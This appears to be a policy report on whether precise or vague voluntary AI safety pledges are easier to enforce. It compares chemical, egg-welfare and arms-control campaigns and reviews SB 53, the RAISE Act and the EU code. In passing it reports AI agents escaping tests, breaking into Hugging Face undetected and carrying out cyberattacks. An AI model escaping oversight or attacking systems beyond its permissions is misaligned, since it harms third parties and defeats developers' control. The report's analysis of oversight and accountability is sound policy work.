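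Journalists who cannot establish a breach usually report an accusation and a denial. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported in its headline that OpenAI disputed the claim. By contrast, when the American supermarket chain Kroger missed its deadline to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025, Humane World for Animals ran the headline *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Humane World for Animals is a campaign group, so its headline would be blunter than a newspaper's anyway. But Kroger could argue only about why it had missed the deadline, while OpenAI could dispute whether it had done anything wrong.

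Vague wording also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. The companies that signed the White House commitments promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, but Transformer reported in 2024 that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch told the publication that even a programme with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment". A company that paid for every kind of report would have more flaws to fix and more bad news to manage, but like its rivals, it could claim only that it had kept its promise.

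A signed pledge may also weaken the case for a law, because politicians can point to it as evidence that the industry is already acting. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. A precise pledge could delay a law in the same way, but if companies missed it, supporters of the law could cite the failure, whereas a vague pledge may leave them no clear failure to cite. There is little direct evidence, however, that the AI commitments delayed legislation.

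### Loose codes in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has a longer record. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that in such cases a failure often harms the whole industry, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control.

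The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the association let each company choose its own targets. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that a company could meet that requirement by using less office paper. The association had never expelled anyone for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check it.

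King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database of emissions that American factories have to report to the government, and followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. To measure how well a company managed its plants, they compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

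In 1990 the members of Responsible Care were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and they polluted more than their size and business would predict. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members. In their simpler models, members improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because this method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. The evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse is therefore weak.

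The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Its rate of improvement rose after the programme began, but almost all of the increase came from companies outside it. King and Lenox suggest, as one explanation, that the programme shifted attention to non-members. They argue that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes companies look alike and protects the worst of them from blame. After an accident, a careless member could cite its membership as proof that it had followed accepted practice.

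Responsible Care had loose targets, no penalties and no outside checks, so the study cannot show how much of the disappointing result came from the wording. King and Lenox emphasise the lack of penalties. They contrast Responsible Care with a similar scheme for American nuclear plants, which by one account worked well and was backed by a government regulator that could shut a plant down. They also measured only emissions, and members may have done better at preventing accidents. Still, Responsible Care's codes closely resemble the AI commitments, in which companies also promise activities such as testing and research rather than particular results.

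### Egg pledges with a deadline

Animal welfare groups have spent years collecting much more specific promises from companies, such as pledges to buy only cage-free eggs by a certain year. Campaigners count a pledge as fulfilled when the company announces that it has reached 100%. They check the company's public reports, and sometimes ask its suppliers or rely on an outside audit. Some of the same groups promote the Better Chicken Commitment, which has five requirements for chickens raised for meat: more space, better housing, more humane slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside verification.

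The table gives worldwide fulfilment rates from two sources. Betts (2025) announced the results of the Open Wing Alliance's yearly report, and *Tactics In Practice* is a review by Faunalytics, a research group that supports animal advocates.

| Pledges | Date of count | Fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2023 | April 2024 | 89% |
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2024 | July 2025 | 92% |
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2025 | February 2026 | 64% |
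| Better Chicken Commitment, due by 2025 | February 2026 | 6% |

The overall rate fell to 64%, but the rate for pledges due in 2025 must be lower, because the overall figure also includes older pledges that companies had mostly kept. More than 1,000 egg pledges, about 40% of the total, fell due that year. However, the count came only weeks after the deadline, while companies with earlier deadlines had had longer to catch up. Faunalytics also notes that many companies chose their dates under pressure from campaigners, or copied a common benchmark, without working out whether they could meet them.

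Even when pledges are clear, the percentages can mislead because they count companies rather than hens. A reader who replied to Betts pointed out that 92% would overstate progress if the biggest egg buyers kept fewer of their promises. If nine small bakeries kept their pledges and one supermarket chain didn't, the fulfilment rate would be 90%, but most of the eggs could still come from caged hens.

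Clear pledges made failures easy to describe. In November 2026, campaigners named ten companies that had promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025 but had not confirmed doing so in Asia, according to *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz. The campaigners could quote the companies' own figures. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2% of its American hotels were in line with its pledge, but none of those in Greater China. Unilever had reached 100% in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania was 7%, for 2023. The campaigners wrote that the companies had "yet to report" success, because a company's silence does not prove that it failed. Even with clear pledges, they still needed evidence of whether the companies had kept them.

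Some of these companies had already made their promises vaguer. In a policy issued in September 2026, Kraft Heinz kept its pledge for North America and Europe, but for other regions it said only that it would "continue to monitor the availability and affordability of cage-free eggs". Radisson had said in April that it would not set further dated targets where it could not yet see a credible way to meet them. Both companies presumably expected a vague promise to cause them less trouble than a missed deadline.

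Most of the businesses in China that promised cage-free eggs by 2025 have not delivered. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) summarises interviews in which company representatives privately gave their reasons. In the United States, The Humane League (2026), a campaign group, found that most of the food manufacturers it reviewed had followed through, but that some had removed their policies and others had stopped reporting. Its petition page, *Tell Corporate Execs*, lists six global brands that the group accuses of abandoning their commitments. The group could focus on contacting executives because it did not have to argue first about what "cage-free" means.

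Such pressure sometimes works, though often only in part. Ahold Delhaize, which owns several American supermarket chains, delayed its 2025 goal, then committed to 2032 after a campaign. Faunalytics also cites a study of 44 countries over 13 years that linked each new pledge to a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living outside cages, or 3.5 points per 100 pledges, after accounting for new laws. This is a correlation, and companies may be more willing to make pledges where farmers are already changing. But King and Lenox found no such correlation for Responsible Care.

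The Better Chicken Commitment shows that precise wording is not enough to make companies keep a pledge. It is at least as specific as the egg pledge and requires outside verification, yet companies have fulfilled only 6% of the pledges due by 2025, and 76% of those companies have not publicly reported any progress. Faunalytics suggests several reasons: the campaign is newer, the pledge has five parts, and producers resist slower-growing breeds because they cost more. In the model's terms, the audience might readily agree that a company had broken its promise, but keeping the promise costs too much.

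The comparison with AI also has limits. Farmers already know how to keep hens without cages, while nobody knows how to guarantee that a frontier model is safe. Shoppers can also switch supermarkets easily. In one survey of an American chain's customers, 46% said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if the store broke a cage-free promise, though fewer would probably do so in practice. A business that has built its products on one developer's model would find it harder to leave over a late safety report.

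### How an index helps campaigners

An index can supply the standard that a vague promise lacks. Ranking Digital Rights, an American programme, scores technology and telecommunications companies on what they disclose about privacy and freedom of expression. *From Statistics to Stories* (Kogen, 2024) examines how campaigners used the programme's 2018 index, drawing on internal documents and interviews with 14 civil society organisations.

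The campaigners valued the index because it turned anecdotes into numbers and had a published method based on international standards. One said it had made the group's advice to companies, "or our threat", more credible. Five of the organisations were using the data as evidence of corporate failings or expected to. Of the 22 companies that the index ranked at the time, 15 discussed their preliminary results with its staff, and eight of the 12 company representatives Kogen interviewed said their companies had changed their disclosures in ways the index recommended.

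Seven organisations knew of the index and thought it highly relevant, but had used it only superficially. Many campaigners found its more than 10,000 data points overwhelming, and wanted the staff to pick out the "juiciest" findings and write the stories for them. Kogen thought this unrealistic for a small team and suggested training campaigners to find what they needed.

The study has some weaknesses as evidence that indices change companies. It began as an evaluation required by the US State Department, which helped fund the index, and Kogen did not measure press coverage. The changes that companies reported were in disclosure, and a company whose content policy was harmful could still score well by explaining it clearly.

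AI campaigners face a similar problem with the scores for the White House commitments and the safety frameworks. A score of 18% for a framework sounds damning, but a campaigner has to explain 65 criteria to anyone who asks what it means. A single finding is much easier to use, and it points to something companies could change. For example, none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish without suppression.

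### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s could state its demand in one sentence. In 1980 the American arms control researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, as well as missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. People can count tests, warheads and missiles, and supporters did not need to understand nuclear strategy to know what they were asking for.

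The nuclear freeze movement's demand was a sentence short enough to put on a ballot. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York against the arms race, and that autumn voters in nine states approved freeze referendums, while only Arizona's rejected one. The movement grew partly because many Americans were frightened by the arms build-up and by talk of a winnable nuclear war, but the clear demand also let churches, town meetings and state legislatures all endorse the same thing.

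Opponents disputed whether anyone could verify a freeze. Supporters argued that satellites could see missile silos and seismographs could detect underground tests. They also thought a complete halt would be easier to check than a numerical limit, because a single new missile would prove a breach. The Reagan administration replied that satellites could not see inside factories, so the Soviet Union might secretly keep producing warheads or small cruise missiles. Experts also disagreed about how small a nuclear test they could reliably detect. The halt to production was the hardest part of the proposal to verify, since checking it would probably have required inspectors inside Soviet plants. The proposal was also somewhat vague. Many aircraft could carry both nuclear and conventional bombs, so the two sides could have argued about which were designed "primarily" for nuclear use.

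In the model's terms, the campaign made agreement likely but could not guarantee that anyone would notice a breach. It also never got the two governments to promise a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 but voted later that month to fund the MX missile, which a freeze would have stopped. The Senate rejected a similar measure. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a precise demand can attract a large following, but not that governments would have kept a precise promise.

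An AI campaign could make some demands that fit in one sentence and that anyone can check, such as "Publish the safety report on the day you release the model." If it demanded "robust red-teaming," supporters couldn't tell whether they had won.

### The case for accepting loose promises

Campaigners and governments may still have good reasons to accept a loose promise, the simplest being that more companies will sign it. Suppose a loose pledge reduces the danger from each signatory by 2 units and a strict one reduces it by 10. If sixteen companies sign the loose pledge and three sign the strict one, the loose pledge reduces the total danger by 32 units, compared with 30 for the strict one. The companies willing to sign a strict pledge are also likely to be the most careful already, while a loose one might bring in those that most need to improve.

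But that arithmetic depends on the loose pledge having some effect. Responsible Care had about 160 members, and if it did not change what any of them did, more members would not have helped. Egg campaigners also collected roughly 2,500 dated pledges, so precise wording does not always keep companies from signing. They did this by pressing companies one at a time over many years, which would be harder for a government that wants every leading developer to commit publicly by a certain day.

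A loose promise can also help to build a norm. According to King and Lenox, a code without penalties might still change behaviour because members can shame one another, adopt new values, and learn from one another's methods. Some of this seems to have happened in AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published technical reports intended partly to help companies carry out their voluntary commitments, according to Wang and colleagues. Several people told Transformer that the White House commitments were a good first step, partly because they let policymakers see a prototype of a policy in action. Chris Painter of METR added that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely and that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

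Once companies have accepted a norm in public, others can tighten it. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best example. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, its representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In the trade press, Basta called Responsible Care's evolution "remarkable" even if, as some argued, it had begun as a way to head off extensive regulation. The AI commitments became more specific much sooner. The White House promises of 2023 contained no deadline, but the Seoul commitments set one ten months later. However, companies have since loosened some of their own policies, so a norm can also weaken with time.

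Precise promises also carry risks. A company that commits to an unrealistic date may abandon the whole pledge when it misses the deadline, as Unilever has done with its goal of 100% cage-free eggs worldwide. A looser promise to make steady progress might have kept Unilever engaged in Asia, though it would have given campaigners less to complain about if progress stopped.

The most serious risk is choosing the wrong measure. The European Union banned conventional "battery" cages for hens from 2012 but still allows "enriched" cages, and Canada's egg industry has largely moved to these too. Enriched cages give a hen only about 20% more space than conventional ones, along with a perch, a nest box and a mat. A farmer can therefore comply with a ban on conventional cages and still keep hens in cages.

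A similar AI pledge might require 1,000 hours of red-teaming for each new model. A company could spend those hours on easy attacks and truthfully announce that it had kept its pledge. Critics who thought the model dangerous would then have to explain why keeping the pledge did not matter, so public pressure would work in the company's favour. A vague promise of adequate testing would at least let them argue that the tests were inadequate. This objection to precise wording is much weaker for pledges to publish by a set date or name outside testers, because a bad measure is easier to avoid and correct there.

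So it can be sensible to start with a loose promise if someone can later show that it isn't working. Outsiders did this for Responsible Care. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal government report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. But they could do that research only because the government required factories to report their emissions, whether or not the factories had joined the programme. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is probably one of them, since developers largely decide which test results and security failures to disclose.

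## Laws and shared standards that could hold developers to their word

Governments can make AI developers disclose more, as American factories must disclose their emissions, or penalise them for breaking promises they have already made. US regulators are trying to penalise broken promises under old consumer protection laws. California, New York and the European Union have passed AI laws that combine both approaches, but all three rely heavily on safety frameworks the companies write themselves.

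### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) needs no AI law to act against a deceptive promise. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, it has to show three things:

1. The company said something, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead people.
2. It would mislead customers who interpreted it reasonably.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what customers bought or did.

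A vague promise makes the first two much harder to prove. If a company advertises "robust" testing and then tests a model for two days, the FTC has to establish what a reasonable customer would take "robust" to mean. Courts tend to dismiss such words as puffery, or boasting that nobody should rely on. If the company instead writes that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release, one untested release makes the statement false.

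Even a precise promise may not be material, since few people choose a chatbot based on how it was tested for bioweapons risks. But a bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems might well care how the developer contains its models.

A company that sincerely makes a promise and later drops it has not necessarily deceived anyone. The case for deception is stronger if the company ignores a promise that is still on its website. Anthropic's open withdrawal of its promise to pause therefore probably gave regulators weaker grounds for a deception case than silently ignoring the promise would have.

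The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and then seek fines if the company breaks it. In privacy cases, such orders have often lasted 20 years and required regular outside assessments. An order against an AI company could likewise add deadlines and an outside assessor, which its original promise lacked.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, but a spokesperson declined to say more (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The agency had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*), and OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped tests and carried out cyberattacks.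 Technology leaders had signed the new accord at the White House the day before the FTC's confirmation (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

The FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October, according to Washenko (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). It appears to have brought no charges by early December, and it has not publicly identified any statement it considers deceptive.

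California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

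If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, those facts contradict that promise far more directly than they would a promise of "robust" controls. But constant oversight is the state's summary of the promise, so much will depend on OpenAI's exact words.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. On the nuisance claim, the state can argue that OpenAI endangered the public regardless of what it had promised, so vague wording in its commitments would be no defence.

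Florida had already sued OpenAI in June under the state's deceptive practices law. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings. The case is about how OpenAI marketed a product, including to children, not its commitments to governments.

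### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, directly addresses safety frameworks. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold stays the same when a competitor releases a better model, unlike the "current industry frontier" in the White House commitments.

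Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a report no later than the release of each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part;
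- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it is following its framework;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

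Several of these rules fix weaknesses in the voluntary commitments. A company in Google's position with Gemini 2.5 Pro could no longer publish its report 22 days late or stay silent about outside testers. The law exempts models that a company shares primarily to develop or evaluate them, but it would be hard to argue that a release was experimental in this sense if the company had offered the model to hundreds of millions of free users.

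A company may still withhold trade secrets and dangerous details from its reports, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore tell whether the company kept a test secret or never ran it, which they could not do under the White House or Seoul commitments.

The law also protects employees who work on safety and report a violation to the attorney general. Their reports could reveal breaches that outsiders would not otherwise see, such as a skipped test or a neglected security programme.

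The penalties are small, and only the attorney general can sue. A violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold and less for a larger one. A bill analysis from the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry.

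Lawmakers also exempted misleading statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. A company with an ambiguous framework can therefore argue that it honestly believed it had complied. But the exemption covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework may still have broken the separate duty to follow it.

### The company still writes the rules

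SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but mostly leaves the company to decide what to do about them. For example, the company must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, but the law does not set a minimum. The law also still uses the phrase "as appropriate" in its rule that companies review their frameworks every year.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. If each firm promise in a framework independently has a 10% chance of being broken in a given year, a company with ten promises has a 65% chance of breaking at least one, while a company with three has a 27% chance. The first company can therefore lower its legal risk by deleting seven promises, without making any model safer.

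The Midas Project based its February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Since May, however, OpenAI's framework under SB 53 has been the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". This document leaves out the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development of a Critical model, so breaking that promise might no longer violate OpenAI's duty under the law to follow its framework.

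The legal document is also loosely worded. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and that it estimates risks with its tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Most of its tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory". OpenAI never specifies how much remaining risk is acceptable, although whether it may deploy a model depends on this.

The law applies most directly to the weaker of OpenAI's two documents. OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for keeping both. The Preparedness Framework is partly meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, and a company may experiment more freely in a document where not every sentence creates a legal duty.

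SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them, so the law still partly covers the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, which would help a prosecutor argue that the public was entitled to rely on both. But the state would have to prove that a statement was misleading, not just that OpenAI had broken a promise.

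A company that cuts promises from its legal framework must still cover all ten subjects and justify each material change in public, where graders and journalists can criticize its reasons.

### The first disputes under SB 53

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, this time over its Astra releases. It said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

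This charge is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because the law requires summaries of the assessments by the day of release. OpenAI might reply that the test results in its safety documents for Astra serve as the required summary, since the law lets companies put the information in a system card. Outsiders could then read those documents and judge whether they contain enough.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the July break-in. Under the law, a company that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if someone dies or is injured, because lawmakers narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

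Bonta opened a formal investigation of the break-in in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The lawsuit followed in November. SB 53 is not on the complaint's title page, but it could still play a part because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. As of early December 2026, the state does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

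On 21 August, a month after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

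OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 a year before asking California for more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems and was suspicious of the change. He thought the new costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, but accepted that the safeguards might be necessary.

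The argument that regulation would shield large companies from smaller competitors is weak while the law's main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, though lawmakers could lower that figure. A bigger problem is that "monitoring" could become another vague term. OpenAI was already monitoring some of its training runs when its models broke into Hugging Face. An amendment would need to specify which runs a company must monitor and how quickly it must be able to stop one.

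### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then brought it closer to SB 53. The two laws define catastrophic risk the same way. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
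|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state oversight office | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

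New York's law requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California's allows 15 days. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was more important than the reporting deadline, but lawmakers dropped it when they revised the law. "Unreasonable" is vague too, but a court would have decided what it meant, and a company could not have escaped the ban by rewriting its own framework.

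The European Union published a code of practice in July 2025 to explain how companies can comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies in another way.

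The code is more specific than SB 53 in several places. All signatories to the safety chapter must assess the same four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must send the Commission a report on each covered model. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

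Because OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* for both the code and SB 53, California may be able to enforce some of the code's detail through that document. For instance, OpenAI promises in the framework to decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

The code still lets each company define how much risk is acceptable, and companies submit much of what they write under it to the Commission in confidence. Mistral AI could therefore have a framework that satisfies the code even though outsiders have never found one. But the Commission has powers that nobody had under the Seoul commitments: it can demand documents, test a model itself and reject a company's interpretation, subject to the EU's courts.

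The fines are also large enough to matter. A company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission had held these powers for only four months by early December 2026, so it is too early to know how strictly it will use them.

### One threshold for every company

If each company writes its own threshold, even a well-enforced law will hold competitors to different standards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six. OpenAI rated its model High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so it required no precautions for the more capable model, though Anthropic may have taken some anyway.

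The researchers propose common minimum thresholds, which companies could exceed. The clearest one is for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months", while Anthropic's requires double the usual pace over a year. Google DeepMind's refers only to progress "substantially accelerating".

To compare the first two, Anterola and colleagues calculate how much extra progress each would involve, taking "several months" to mean three and assuming the same baseline pace:

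OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3/12 = 1 extra year of progress

Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12/12 = 1 extra year of progress

They therefore propose a common threshold of progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Anthropic's best model scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos scored 161 when it came out 134 days later. That is about 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16.4 points a year, so Mythos did not cross the threshold.

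A common formula would improve on wording that each company interprets for itself, because anyone with the same scores and dates would get the same answer. When Anthropic clarified its research threshold in April and July 2026, outsiders could only read its explanation, but such a formula would let them check the result.

However, a company could avoid crossing the formula's threshold by delaying a release. Suppose its new model scores 21 points higher than its last one. If the company releases the model 92 days after the last one, progress is 5.1 times the trend, which crosses the threshold. If it waits another 30 days, the figure falls to 3.8, which does not, even though the model hasn't changed. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that auditors may need to check capabilities earlier.

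The scores for Mythos also came from Anthropic, using benchmarks it selected. A minimum that fits all three companies' existing wording is bound to be undemanding. It would mainly stop companies from weakening their thresholds further.

For cyberattacks, the researchers suggest that a model should trigger safeguards if its success rate in the simulated network attack is distinguishable from zero. With the statistical test they chose, one success is enough. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50, so the number of attempts largely determines how strict the rule is. They insist on fixing that number in advance but do not propose one. For biological weapons, they conclude that there is not yet enough evidence to set a common threshold.

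No government has adopted these thresholds. Anterola and colleagues call the cyber threshold "verifiable now but not yet enforceable", because SB 53 penalises developers only for failing to follow their own frameworks.

### Making developers argue that a model is safe

A threshold puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model has crossed it, while a safety case puts it on the company, which has to argue that its system is "acceptably safe" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). If it cannot, it should not go ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments consider using safety cases to judge whether companies comply with future regulation.

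OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply safety cases to training runs, an approach that could catch a dangerous model long before its release. But somebody still has to decide how safe is "acceptably safe" and how much evidence is enough. If the company both writes and accepts the argument, a safety case may be no more demanding than a well-written system card.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains a simpler version of a safety case. The company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement might no longer hold. It does not specifically promise to publish this justification. Publishing it, with dangerous details removed, would let outsiders challenge the reasoning instead of arguing over whether a model had crossed a threshold.

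On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency.

The Seoul commitments were weakest on independent checks and disclosure, so these are sensible priorities. But the compact is only a proposal, and the hard part will be agreeing on who checks companies and what happens to those that fail. If negotiators leave those questions to each developer, they will repeat the main weakness of the Seoul commitments.

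### What an outside auditor could check

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A company has to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a model, but it could truthfully report that none did. Requiring an annual outside audit would close that gap.

How much an auditor can verify depends on how precisely the framework is worded. If it requires the company to test a model before release, an auditor can look for dated test records. But when a framework calls for "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor can confirm little more than that someone at the company considered them appropriate. Audits therefore work best alongside precise promises or common thresholds, and help much less when the framework is vague.

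Even with a common standard, an auditor would need deep access. Anterola and colleagues estimate that safeguards on a model as capable as Mythos would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with open public access to keep the extra harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year. They stress that this figure rests on rough assumptions. To test a company's claim to have met such a target, an auditor would have to measure how often false customers pass identity checks, how often users get round the model's refusals and how much misuse the company's monitoring misses.

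A confidential audit could keep that information from the public, but ensuring the auditor's independence is harder. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and a small evaluation firm may hesitate to offend one of its few possible customers. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund like the one the Brennan Center proposed for election accords.

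An auditor also needs someone to act on its findings. In Europe, the Commission could order a company to fix a dangerous weakness even if the company's own framework allowed that weakness. In California, if an auditor found that a company had fully followed a weak framework, the attorney general would have no violation of that framework to penalise.
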